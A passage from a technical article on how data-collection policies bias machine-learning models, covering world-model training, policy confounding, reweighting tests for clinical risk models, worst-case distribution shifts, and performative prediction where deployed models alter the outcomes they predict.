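The inner step searches for the policy $\beta$ whose states and actions would give the model $M$ the largest loss, and the outer step trains the model to reduce that loss. The method cannot run $\beta$ in the real environment, so it approximates its effect by reweighting recorded transitions. It trains one classifier to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates, and another to do the same using only the state and action. Comparing the two isolates errors in the predicted next state, and training then gives more weight to the transitions where those errors are largest.

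The researchers tested GALILEO on a food-delivery platform whose managers paid couriers larger allowances when few were available. An ordinary model trained on these records predicted that larger allowances reduce the supply of couriers. A planner using that model would have cancelled the allowances. GALILEO predicted that larger allowances increase supply, and it also ranked cases from a randomised trial better than the ordinary model did. When the platform used GALILEO to set allowances in six cities, supply was 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points higher than under the managers' policy.

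On simulated robots, controllers trained inside GALILEO's models reached 51% of the best achievable score on average, compared with 21% for those trained inside ordinary models. These tests lasted only 10 to 40 steps because errors accumulated too quickly over the usual 1,000. On one of the three robots, no method produced a usable controller.

GALILEO's theory requires overlap, and reweighting cannot add left turns that the recordings lack. The 2026 work on robot video models has therefore focused mainly on collecting different data, sometimes together with new training objectives such as WorldSync's.

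### Training an agent inside its world model

Even varied data may not suit the agent that uses the model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained agents on 31 simulated tasks with DreamerV3, which trains agents inside a learned world model. *Active* agents collected their own data as they learned. *Passive* agents started with all the data an active agent had collected. *Tandem* agents received the same batches in the same order as an active agent and differed from it only in their random initial weights.

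The passive and tandem agents generally did worse than the active agent, although their data had been good enough to train a successful agent. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Its final route passed through places that appeared a median of 650 times in the data, compared with 55 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of self-correction. An agent that practises inside a world model learns to seek out places where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. An active agent then goes there, finds no reward, and adds the experience to its data. The other agents cannot do this, so they continue to exploit the error. The world model is not the only cause, however, because performance still fell, to varying degrees, when the researchers gave the passive and tandem agents a world model equivalent to the active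 agent's.

Data from agents that explored for the sake of exploring reduced the problem, while expert demonstrations alone were not enough for high performance. Agents trained on existing data recovered the active agent's performance after collecting new interaction data equal to about 6% of the existing data. They collected it when the world model's errors suggested that they had reached unfamiliar states. If a developer can use the robot at all, a little data from the new policy may therefore help more than a large addition to the old dataset.

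### Policy confounding

An agent that learns from its own experience can also create the correlations that later mislead it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. In the paper's example, an agent at the entrance of a maze sees a green or purple signal that shows which of two goals is correct. The agent sees the signal only at the entrance, but can remember it.

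Trained agents take an upper path after one signal and a lower path after the other. Once they have settled into this habit, their location reveals which signal they saw, so they can forget the signal and choose the goal by location alone. When ice was added to the middle of the maze, agents slipped from one path to the other, and their performance dropped sharply because they could no longer tell which goal was right.

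The confounders in the clinical examples were missing from the records. Here the agent observed everything it needed, but its own policy made part of that information redundant. In the notation of the aspirin example, let $\Phi$ be the information that the agent keeps about its situation. The policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some action $a$,

$$P^\pi(\Phi' \mid \Phi, a) \neq P^\pi(\Phi' \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi), a),$$

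or if the same holds for the expected reward. The left side describes what follows when the agent arrives in its usual way, and the right side what follows if someone places it there regardless of its history. Such an agent is no counterexample to Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns agents that do well after many changes to their environment.

Training on experience from several policies reduces the problem, because the agent then reaches the same place by different routes. Methods that learn only from the current policy are more exposed. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common ingredient of such methods gives some protection. It is the *advantage*, the return expected after an action minus the average return expected in that situation:

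$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)).$$

Researchers introduced it to make training less noisy. Suau proves that one can also write it as

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big),$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the average return of all the other states and actions that look the same to the agent. The first factor shrinks the effect of common cases and leaves that of rare ones almost unchanged.

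In one of Suau's examples, an agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent considers only its location, always walks on towards the door, and has the key on 99% of its visits to a certain spot. Walking on earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training uses these returns directly, each visit with the key strengthens the habit by 1, and a visit without it has no effect. If training uses advantages instead, it subtracts the average return of 0.99, which leaves 0.01 with the key and −0.99 without it. Over 100 visits, the 99 with the key add up to 0.99 and the one without it adds −0.99. These cancel, so training no longer strengthens walking on based on location alone, but it still strengthens walking on when the agent has the key.

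In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped when they had to leave their usual routes, and agents trained on returns alone did not. But advantages do not always protect agents. The agents that failed on the ice had learned with PPO, which normally uses advantages. Suau also found that technical choices, such as how many cases the agent processes at a time, can strongly affect what it learns to rely on. If the agent never reaches the spot without the key, the average return there is 1 and every advantage is 0, so training neither strengthens nor corrects the habit. Starting some episodes near the door without the key would provide the missing cases.

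## Testing a model for stability and for robustness

None of these methods guarantees that a particular model will be stable or robust, so developers have to test it. Suppose a developer has data from two regimes, A and B. The developer can train the same learner separately on data from each regime, then score both models on held-out cases from both regimes, which gives four results.

In the invented asthma table, doctors send 95% of asthmatics to intensive care under policy A and 10% under policy B. If half of the patients have asthma and the model has no other feature, the AUCs are:

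| | Tested in regime A | Tested in regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in regime A | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Trained in regime B | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Each column compares two training policies on the same patients, and each row shows how one fixed model performs when the policy changes. A hospital that retrains its model and tests it on patients from the same period would see only 0.51 and then 0.60. It would conclude that the model had improved, and might never learn that the old model had become worse than guessing.

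The stability test uses the same two models but needs no outcomes. The developer runs both models on the same cases and compares their predictions. Here the prediction for an asthmatic rises from 8.6% to 18.8%, although the two AUCs in the first column barely differ. Comparing the parameters is also useful for a logistic regression, but not for a neural network. For a world model, the cases should include the same states with different actions, as in the tests of action sensitivity.

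### How much variation is ordinary

Two models trained in the same regime also differ, because they learned from different samples. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring this variation with the *bootstrap*. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the training patients, with replacement, repeats every step of model building on it, and applies the new model to the original patients. After at least 200 repetitions, each patient has a range of predictions.

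They tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, with a logistic regression that predicted death within 30 days. With all 40,830 patients, the resampled models gave estimates between 15% and 25% for someone with a predicted risk of 20%. With a random 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. The AUC showed little of this instability, since 95% of the resampled models trained on the small sample scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These models ranked patients about equally well overall, but their risk estimates and calibration curves varied widely.

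Predictions for an individual patient can vary widely between models even when the average prediction varies much less. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 models, each trained on 100 patients. The average predicted risk was between 42% and 58% in 95% of the models, but one patient with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 training patients, predictions for such a patient varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

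Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce two different models. The network starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them can determine which of many equally good models the training finds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently when the data change.

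One example is a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three types of network unit. On ordinary test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they found true cases without false alarms. To imitate a hospital with different routines, the researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. When two versions differed only in their seed, the decisions that changed in one were mostly for different patients and times than those that changed in the other.

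Timestamps added little to the models' accuracy on the original data. A version trained without them did equally well on the ordinary test, so in this case the developers could remove one source of dependence without reducing accuracy.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of seeds from that of new data by training each model 100 times. They measured the width of the range that held the central 95% of a patient's predictions. With 500 training cases, and for simulated patients whose true risks were between 40% and 50%, new samples gave a width of 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for a network with two hidden layers. New seeds alone gave a width of 14 points for the network, and zero for logistic regression if its fitting procedure involved no randomness. For the network,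 new seeds therefore produced only a little over a quarter of the width that new samples did in this group, although Miller and Blume describe the two sources of variation as comparable in size.

They also calculated how often two versions of a model put the same patient on different sides of a decision threshold. On the GUSTO-I data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the 7% threshold, so much of this variation would not have changed a decision.

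A test of stability therefore has to compare how much models differ between regimes with how much they differ within each regime. Suppose a patient's predictions have a 95% range of 49 points and are roughly normally distributed. Two models trained in the same regime will differ by about 14 points on average for this patient. The shift of 0.083 that the ordinary model showed between regimes A and B in the 2017 hospital simulation would be hard to distinguish from this noise. The developer should train several models in each regime, using samples of the same size and new seeds, and compare the average prediction for each patient. Averaging reduces the noise from seeds and resampling, but it doesn't remove error due to peculiarities of the original dataset, which all bootstrap samples share.

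Low variation within one regime is not evidence of stability across regimes. Every bootstrap sample of the pneumonia records would have come from hospitals that sent asthmatics to intensive care, so most models trained on those samples would probably have learned that asthma was protective. The same limit applies to the method in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), which uses resampling during training to make individual predictions vary less.

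### Imitating a second regime with weights

Many developers have data from only one regime but know what the new policy would be. They can imitate the second regime by giving each recorded case the weight

$$w(x,a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}.$$

This works because a change of policy alters only one factor in the probability of a case, $P(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,a)$, provided that the records contain every confounder. Multiplying by the weight replaces the old policy with the new one. For any quantity $g$ that one can calculate from a case, such as a model's loss,

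$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,g].$$

If the hospital has recorded 1,000 asthmatics under policy A and plans to adopt policy B, each intensive-care patient has a weight of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and each ordinary-ward patient has a weight of 0.90/0.05, or 18.

| | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 950 | 76 | 0.105 | 100 | 8 |
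| Ordinary ward | 50 | 10 | 18 | 900 | 180 |

The weighted death rate is 18.8%, the correct average risk under policy B, even though only 8.6% of these patients died.

Refitting the model with these weights tests its stability. When the data also include 1,000 patients without asthma, whose treatment does not change, the model's weight for asthma moves from −0.11 to +0.79, as it would with real data from regime B. Resampling the patients and repeating both fits would give a standard error of about 0.3 for this change of 0.90, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

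Scoring the old model on weighted held-out patients tests its robustness. Its AUC drops from 0.51 to 0.40, and its mean squared error for asthmatics rises from 0.079 to 0.163. Most of the rise in error occurs because deaths are harder to predict among the weighted patients. A refitted model that also ignores treatment still has an error of 0.153 on them. The old model's wrong prediction accounts for only 0.010 of the increase, so one should compare its score with both its earlier score and the refitted model's.

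The weighted estimate depends almost entirely on the 50 ward patients. If seven of them had died instead of ten, it would have been 13.4%. A common measure of this loss of information is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is about 62. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from roughly 9% to 29%. For a milder change, from 95% to 80% in intensive care, the weights are 0.84 and 4 and the effective sample size is 679. Weighting is therefore much better suited to moderate changes of policy than to reversals.

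The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high. If the hospital had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, all 1,000 would have the same weight of 0.1 and the effective sample size would be 1,000. But the records would contain no asthmatics on an ordinary ward, where policy B would put 90% of them. The average weight shows this problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.1. It also helps detect errors in the estimated old policy, which hospitals seldom have in writing. If a developer estimated that 4% of asthmatics stayed on the ward when the true figure was 5%, the average weight would be 1.22.

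The same weighting can be used to evaluate a model that predicts risk under one fixed treatment. To check predictions of risk without intensive care, an evaluator would give each of the 50 ward patients a weight of 20 and everyone else a weight of zero. *Prediction under interventions* compares the average prediction with the weighted share of patients who have the outcome, first overall and then within groups of similar predicted risk. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) defines a corresponding AUC, based on the outcomes patients would have under the specified treatment.

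### What refitting can detect

Buja and colleagues use refitting to look for misspecification, without any particular new policy in mind. They choose one input of a regression and weight the cases by a bell curve centered on one value of that input. They refit the model, record the coefficient, and repeat this at nine values spread over the input's range. If the model is well-specified, the coefficient stays the same apart from noise, which they measure by bootstrapping the whole procedure. The sign change for minority share in the Los Angeles homelessness data came from this test. The R package *maars* (2021) implements it.

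Their theorem covers weights that depend only on the model's inputs. Policy weights depend on the features and the action, so the theorem applies to them only if the action is also an input. If it isn't, refitting with these weights can change even a model of the right form, because the weights change the mix of treatments that each prediction averages over. If the action is an input, a change beyond ordinary noise means that the model's form is wrong or that its penalty is affecting the fit. For example, the earlier linear model, with one coefficient for asthma and one for intensive care, would fail this test.

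A flexible enough model always passes the reweighting test. If it estimates a separate risk for every combination of features and treatment, reweighting cannot change its estimates, because all patients with the same combination have the same weight and the weights cancel. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, reweighting the first hospital's records to match any other treatment rate leaves the death rates at 18.5% with treatment and 13% without it. Real data from the second hospital would have given 6.5% with treatment and 37% without it. Passing the test therefore shows that a model does not depend on the recorded part of the policy, but not that the records contain all the reasons for treatment.

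Weighting can also give wrong results if something other than the policy changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because people use the service less, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces their activity with zero. The features may look the same in both cases, but only the first change makes cancellations more likely.

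The researchers used two methods to estimate, without new outcomes, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. One reweighted old cases to match the new features. The other, *optimal transport*, changed the features of old cases but kept their outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate, and of assuming that the score had stayed the same.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
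|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for one kind of change but worse than no method for the other. When both changes occurred together, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce known pipeline faults on old labelled data and also reweight for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in their simulations, but it requires engineers to record what went wrong in the pipeline. A hospital has the same difficulty when blood tests become rarer in its records, because its doctors may be ordering fewer tests or its software may be losing the results.

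### Searching for the most harmful shift

When nobody knows what the next policy will be, a developer can search for the change that would do the most damage. In their 2021 paper on evaluating robustness, Subbaswamy and colleagues do this with existing test data. The developer chooses variables $W$ whose mechanism may change, such as test orders, and variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed, such as age and disease. The method then finds the subsample of a chosen size $s$ on which the model has the highest expected loss:

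$$R_s = \max_{0 \le h \le 1}\ \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\ell\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = s.$$

Here $h$ is the share of cases with given values of $W$ and $Z$ that go into the subsample. The constraint requires the subsample to include the same fraction of every kind of patient, so it has the same ages and the same rate of disease as the full data but a different pattern of testing. A subsample of size $s$ can make an action at most $1/s$ times as common, which limits the shift. In the asthma example, policy B makes ward care 18 times as common, so the search would include that change only for subsamples of 5.6% of the data or less.

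The researchers tested a random forest that diagnosed sepsis in emergency patients. Staff at the training hospital ordered laboratory tests for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subsample found by the search reached the 23% ordering rate when it contained 39% of the sample. The model's estimated accuracy on this subsample roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the theory predicts only that the real accuracy should not be lower than the estimate.

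The model did worst where test orders were no longer associated with sepsis, as would happen in a hospital that tests nearly everyone. A second model, trained with the surgery estimator, did better, although the difference was statistically clear only for subsamples of 10% or less. Doubling the ordering rate reduced the first model's accuracy only slightly, but accuracy is a lenient measure here. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the method keeps that rate fixed, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subsample.

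Thams and colleagues object that the worst subsample can represent a policy no hospital would adopt. In their simulated example, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A subsample of 27% can then consist of healthy patients who all had the test and sick patients who all went without it. They propose changing the testing rule itself by a limited amount. If $O=1$ means that a doctor orders the test, $D=1$ that the patient has the disease, and $z$ stands for the patient's other features, the new rule is

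$$\operatorname{logit} P_\delta(O=1 \mid D, z) = \operatorname{logit} P(O=1 \mid D, z) + \delta_0(1-D) + \delta_1 D.$$

With $\delta_0=\delta_1=1$, doctors test 88% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones, as a cautious hospital might. The developer limits the size of $\delta$ and looks within that limit for the value that gives the highest loss. In the simulation, a small uniform increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance, a large one made it worse, and a decrease did more harm than an increase.

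One can estimate the loss for each $\delta$ with weights, but large weights make these estimates noisy, and the search may then select a shift only because its loss was overestimated. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the current policy by a quadratic function of $\delta$, which they can estimate without weights. They compared the two approaches on a classifier that labels synthetic face images as male or female, with 31 parameters for shifts in attributes such as baldness.

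The classifier was 91.2% accurate before any shift. The quadratic method found shifts that lowered its accuracy to 87.4% on average, close to the 86.3% it predicted. The search with weights predicted a fall to 82.1%, but its shifts lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. However, the quadratic approximation is reliable only for small shifts, so it could not replace weights for a change as large as the one from policy A to policy B.

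A later version of the subsample method also describes the patients it finds. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using the records of 60,998 admissions. The AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of cases. The method produced rules describing 13 groups in which the model did poorly, such as patients with both anaemia and lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81.

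A model can score poorly in the worst subsample without being wrong. A search for high losses also picks out patients whose outcomes are hard for any model to predict, and the AUC can fall because the mix of patients has changed, as it did under the new admission rule in the earlier example. The researchers therefore retrained the model with more patients from the group with anaemia and lung disease. Its AUC for that group improved, so at least part of the gap was an error that more data could correct.

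### Measuring the shift that breaks a model

The searches above require the developer to choose the size of the shift in advance. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains that the developer can instead choose an unacceptable result and calculate the smallest shift that would produce it. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* does this for a model's loss. In one example, a logistic regression has a loss of 0.1, and the method finds the smallest change to the data that raises it to 0.5. The change can both reweight cases and alter their feature values, and the developer sets how heavily each counts toward the size of the change.

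*The s-value* (2021) applies the idea to a single parameter. It takes the smallest shift that would bring the parameter to zero, and converts its size to a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \max_{P:\ \theta(P)=0} \exp\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution $P$ is from the original $P_0$, so an s-value near 1 means that a small shift is enough to eliminate the effect. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in younger patients and raises it by 5 in older ones, and each group makes up half of the data. The average benefit is 2.5 percentage points, but it disappears if the share of younger patients falls to a third, which gives an s-value of 0.94 for shifts in age. The average could therefore mislead a hospital with mostly older patients.

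These methods can only reweight or alter cases already in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues noted in 2021 that one cannot tell from emergency department data how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) addresses situations where data from several environments do not fully determine the worst-case loss. For linear models, it estimates the directions in which the training environments differ and combines them with an assumed upper limit on the size of the true causal coefficients. This gives the developer a usable worst-case figure that depends partly on the assumed limit.

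### Sensitivity analysis for unrecorded reasons

Calculations on the records alone cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder. *Sensitivity analysis* shows how strong such a confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues suggest using ideas from sensitivity analysis to map out the models that fit the same data equally well.

The hospital with unrecorded severity treated half of its patients, and 18.5% of the treated and 13% of the untreated died. Suppose that, under the same care, the patients whom the doctors chose to treat would be $k$ times as likely to die as the others. Without treatment, their risk would be $13k\%$, and with treatment, the other patients' risk would be $18.5/k\%$. Averaging over the two halves gives

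$$P(Y[0]=1) = \frac{13 + 13k}{2}\,\%, \qquad P(Y[1]=1) = \frac{18.5 + 18.5/k}{2}\,\%.$$

| Assumed $k$ | Risk if nobody gets treatment | Risk if everybody gets treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 18.5% |
| 1.42 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 13.9% |
| 2.85 | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The treatment looks harmful if $k$ is below 1.42 and beneficial if $k$ is above it. The true value in this invented example is 2.85, which gives the correct risks of 25% and 12.5%, but every row fits the hospital's records equally well. Doctors who know they usually treated the sickest patients could dismiss the first two rows. If they cannot choose among the others, the developer should report a range of risks.

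Recorded confounders offer a rough guide to plausible values of $k$. If older patients receive treatment more often, for example, the developer can calculate how much more likely the treated patients were to die because of their age alone. If age accounts for a ratio of 1.2, a single unrecorded factor would have to matter much more than age to reach 1.42. But doctors may have relied on such a factor, perhaps how ill a patient looked. If the hospital chose the treatment at random for some of its patients, $k$ would be 1 among them apart from chance, and the developer could measure the treatment's effect directly from their death rates.

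## Retraining a model that influences the decisions it learns from

Once a hospital acts on a model's scores, the model becomes part of the data-collection policy. Doctors treat patients with high scores, the treatment prevents some deaths, and the new records show few deaths among such patients. A model trained on those records then gives such patients low scores. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to influenza vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, influenza becomes rare, and someone who sees only the new figures may conclude that the vaccine is unnecessary.

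Unlike the active agents in the world-model experiments, a hospital often cannot discover its errors by acting on them. If it overestimates a patient's risk, it treats the patient, so nobody finds out what would have happened without treatment.

### Retraining step by step

Suppose that a group of patients has a 20% risk of death without treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, and their treatment lowers the risk by half the predicted value. The first model, trained before anyone used scores, correctly predicts 20%. Treatment then lowers the risk by 10 points, so a retrained model predicts 10%. Doctors now do less, the risk falls by only 5 points, and the next model predicts 15%. The one after that predicts 12.5%. Each prediction $r_t$ determines the next:

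$$r_{t+1} = 0.20 - 0.5\,r_t.$$

The predictions settle at 0.20/1.5, or 13.3%, and are within a tenth of a percentage point of that value after seven retrainings. Further retraining then changes nothing, because the predicted risk matches the death rate. The untreated risk is still 20%, and 133 of every 1,000 patients now die, compared with 100 when the first model prompted more intensive treatment. Yet anyone comparing the first model's predictions with outcomes would have said that it was wrong by a factor of two.

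Retraining may never produce stable predictions. If treatment lowered the risk by the full predicted value, the predictions would alternate between 20% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores always lead to stronger treatment and stronger treatment always lowers the risk, exactly one prediction stays the same after retraining. If the observed risk falls by at least one point for each extra point of predicted risk near that value, predictions that start elsewhere never reach it and end up alternating between two values.

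When doctors use a fixed treatment threshold, there may be no prediction that matches the risk observed after they act on it. Suppose that doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and that treatment halves the risk. For patients whose untreated risk is 20%, a prediction of 20% leads to treatment and an observed risk of 10%. The next model, trained on that outcome, predicts 10%, so doctors treat none of these patients and the observed risk returns to 20%.

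### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank charges an applicant high interest because it predicts a high risk of default, the high interest makes default more likely.

Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases that arises when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. Each retraining finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model produced:

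$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a case's features and outcome. Whether this converges depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data respond to the model. The distance between $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance $W_1$, the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
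- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes when a case or the parameters change.
- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta')\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert.$$

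If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting points closer together, and the parameters converge to a single point.

The average gradient on the data from $\theta'$ is zero at the best parameters for those data. If we switch to the data from $\theta$, the average gradient at the same point changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the two distributions. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so a point where the gradient has size $g$ is at most $g/\gamma$ from the new minimum. Since the distance between the distributions is at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, the best parameters move by at most $(\beta\varepsilon/\gamma)\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$.

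Only the last step involves a deployed model. The rest applies to any two data-collection policies:

$$\lVert \theta^*(\pi) - \theta^*(\pi')\rVert \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,W_1(P_\pi, P_{\pi'}).$$

This puts an upper limit on instability. For a single predicted risk and squared error, $\beta/\gamma$ is 1. The earlier policies A and B gave asthmatics average risks of 8.6% and 18.8%, so the distributions of their outcomes are 10.2 percentage points apart, and the best prediction moves by exactly that much. For other models the limit can be much larger than the actual change, since the parameters of a well-specified model stay the same however far a new policy moves the inputs. In the retraining example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the distance to the final prediction halves with each retraining, which matches the theorem.

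The condition is still the usual starting point for research on retraining. It reappears in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) and in a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), which warns that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues had already constructed a case in which retraining never converges without it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that predictions can destabilise quickly when a small change in the model can cause a jump in the data. Treatment thresholds, which hospitals use widely, cause such jumps. Neural networks generally violate the convexity assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them either.

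### Two meanings of "stable"

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helps produce returns the same model. The prediction of 13.3% is stable in this sense, but it depends on how doctors respond to the score. If their treatment lowered the risk by only a quarter of the predicted value, retraining would settle at 16%. The model is therefore unstable under a change of policy. An accurate model of untreated risk would predict 20% regardless of how doctors responded.

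Liley and colleagues see a practical advantage in performative stability because people trust a model more if its predictions don't keep changing. But stability can also keep patients undertreated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A performatively stable score might be 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the untreated risk justifies and leave the patient's risk at 30%.

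A performatively stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss on the data it produces. In the retraining example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.116, but a model that always predicted 22.5% would have an error of 0.099. That prediction is higher than even the untreated risk, but it leads to more treatment, which makes deaths rarer and outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the lowest-loss model are close when $\varepsilon$ is small. Neither stability nor low loss is a measure of good care, since outcomes would also be easy to predict if every patient died.

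### Predictions that come true because people act on them

In the examples so far, a high score has led to more treatment, but doctors sometimes withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from patients who seem unlikely to benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that rules out ECMO for anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group, their survival may worsen without it. Even if later improvements in ECMO could help these patients, the hospital would never find out because none of them would receive it.

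Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and restricts radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the result could look like this:

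| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing tumours only | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model appears to have improved even though its use caused ten more deaths per hundred patients. The patients it harmed were those it had already predicted would die, so their deaths make its ranking look more accurate.

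A model's AUC can fall because the model improved outcomes. Suppose a hospital treats nobody, and its patients form two equally large groups with risks of death of 10% and 40%. The hospital then uses a model to direct treatment to the high-risk group, which halves that group's risk. Deaths fall from 25% to 15%, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

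Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a hospital starts basing treatment on a model that divides patients into two groups. They assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's.

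| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals meet these assumptions exactly, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, a model deployed without a proper evaluation. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose even when treatment effects were moderate, and the increase sometimes exceeded 0.1. Good performance on historical data, including data from other hospitals, did not guarantee that acting on a model's predictions would help.

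Calibration is no better as a safety check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. A useful model of risk under past care must therefore become miscalibrated, as the first model in the retraining example did. The researchers object that American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring deployed models deals mostly with predictive performance, and they want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes too. They prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which only randomly chosen caregivers see the score, to a before-and-after comparison, which could pick up other changes in care.

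### Measuring accuracy when treatment changes the outcome

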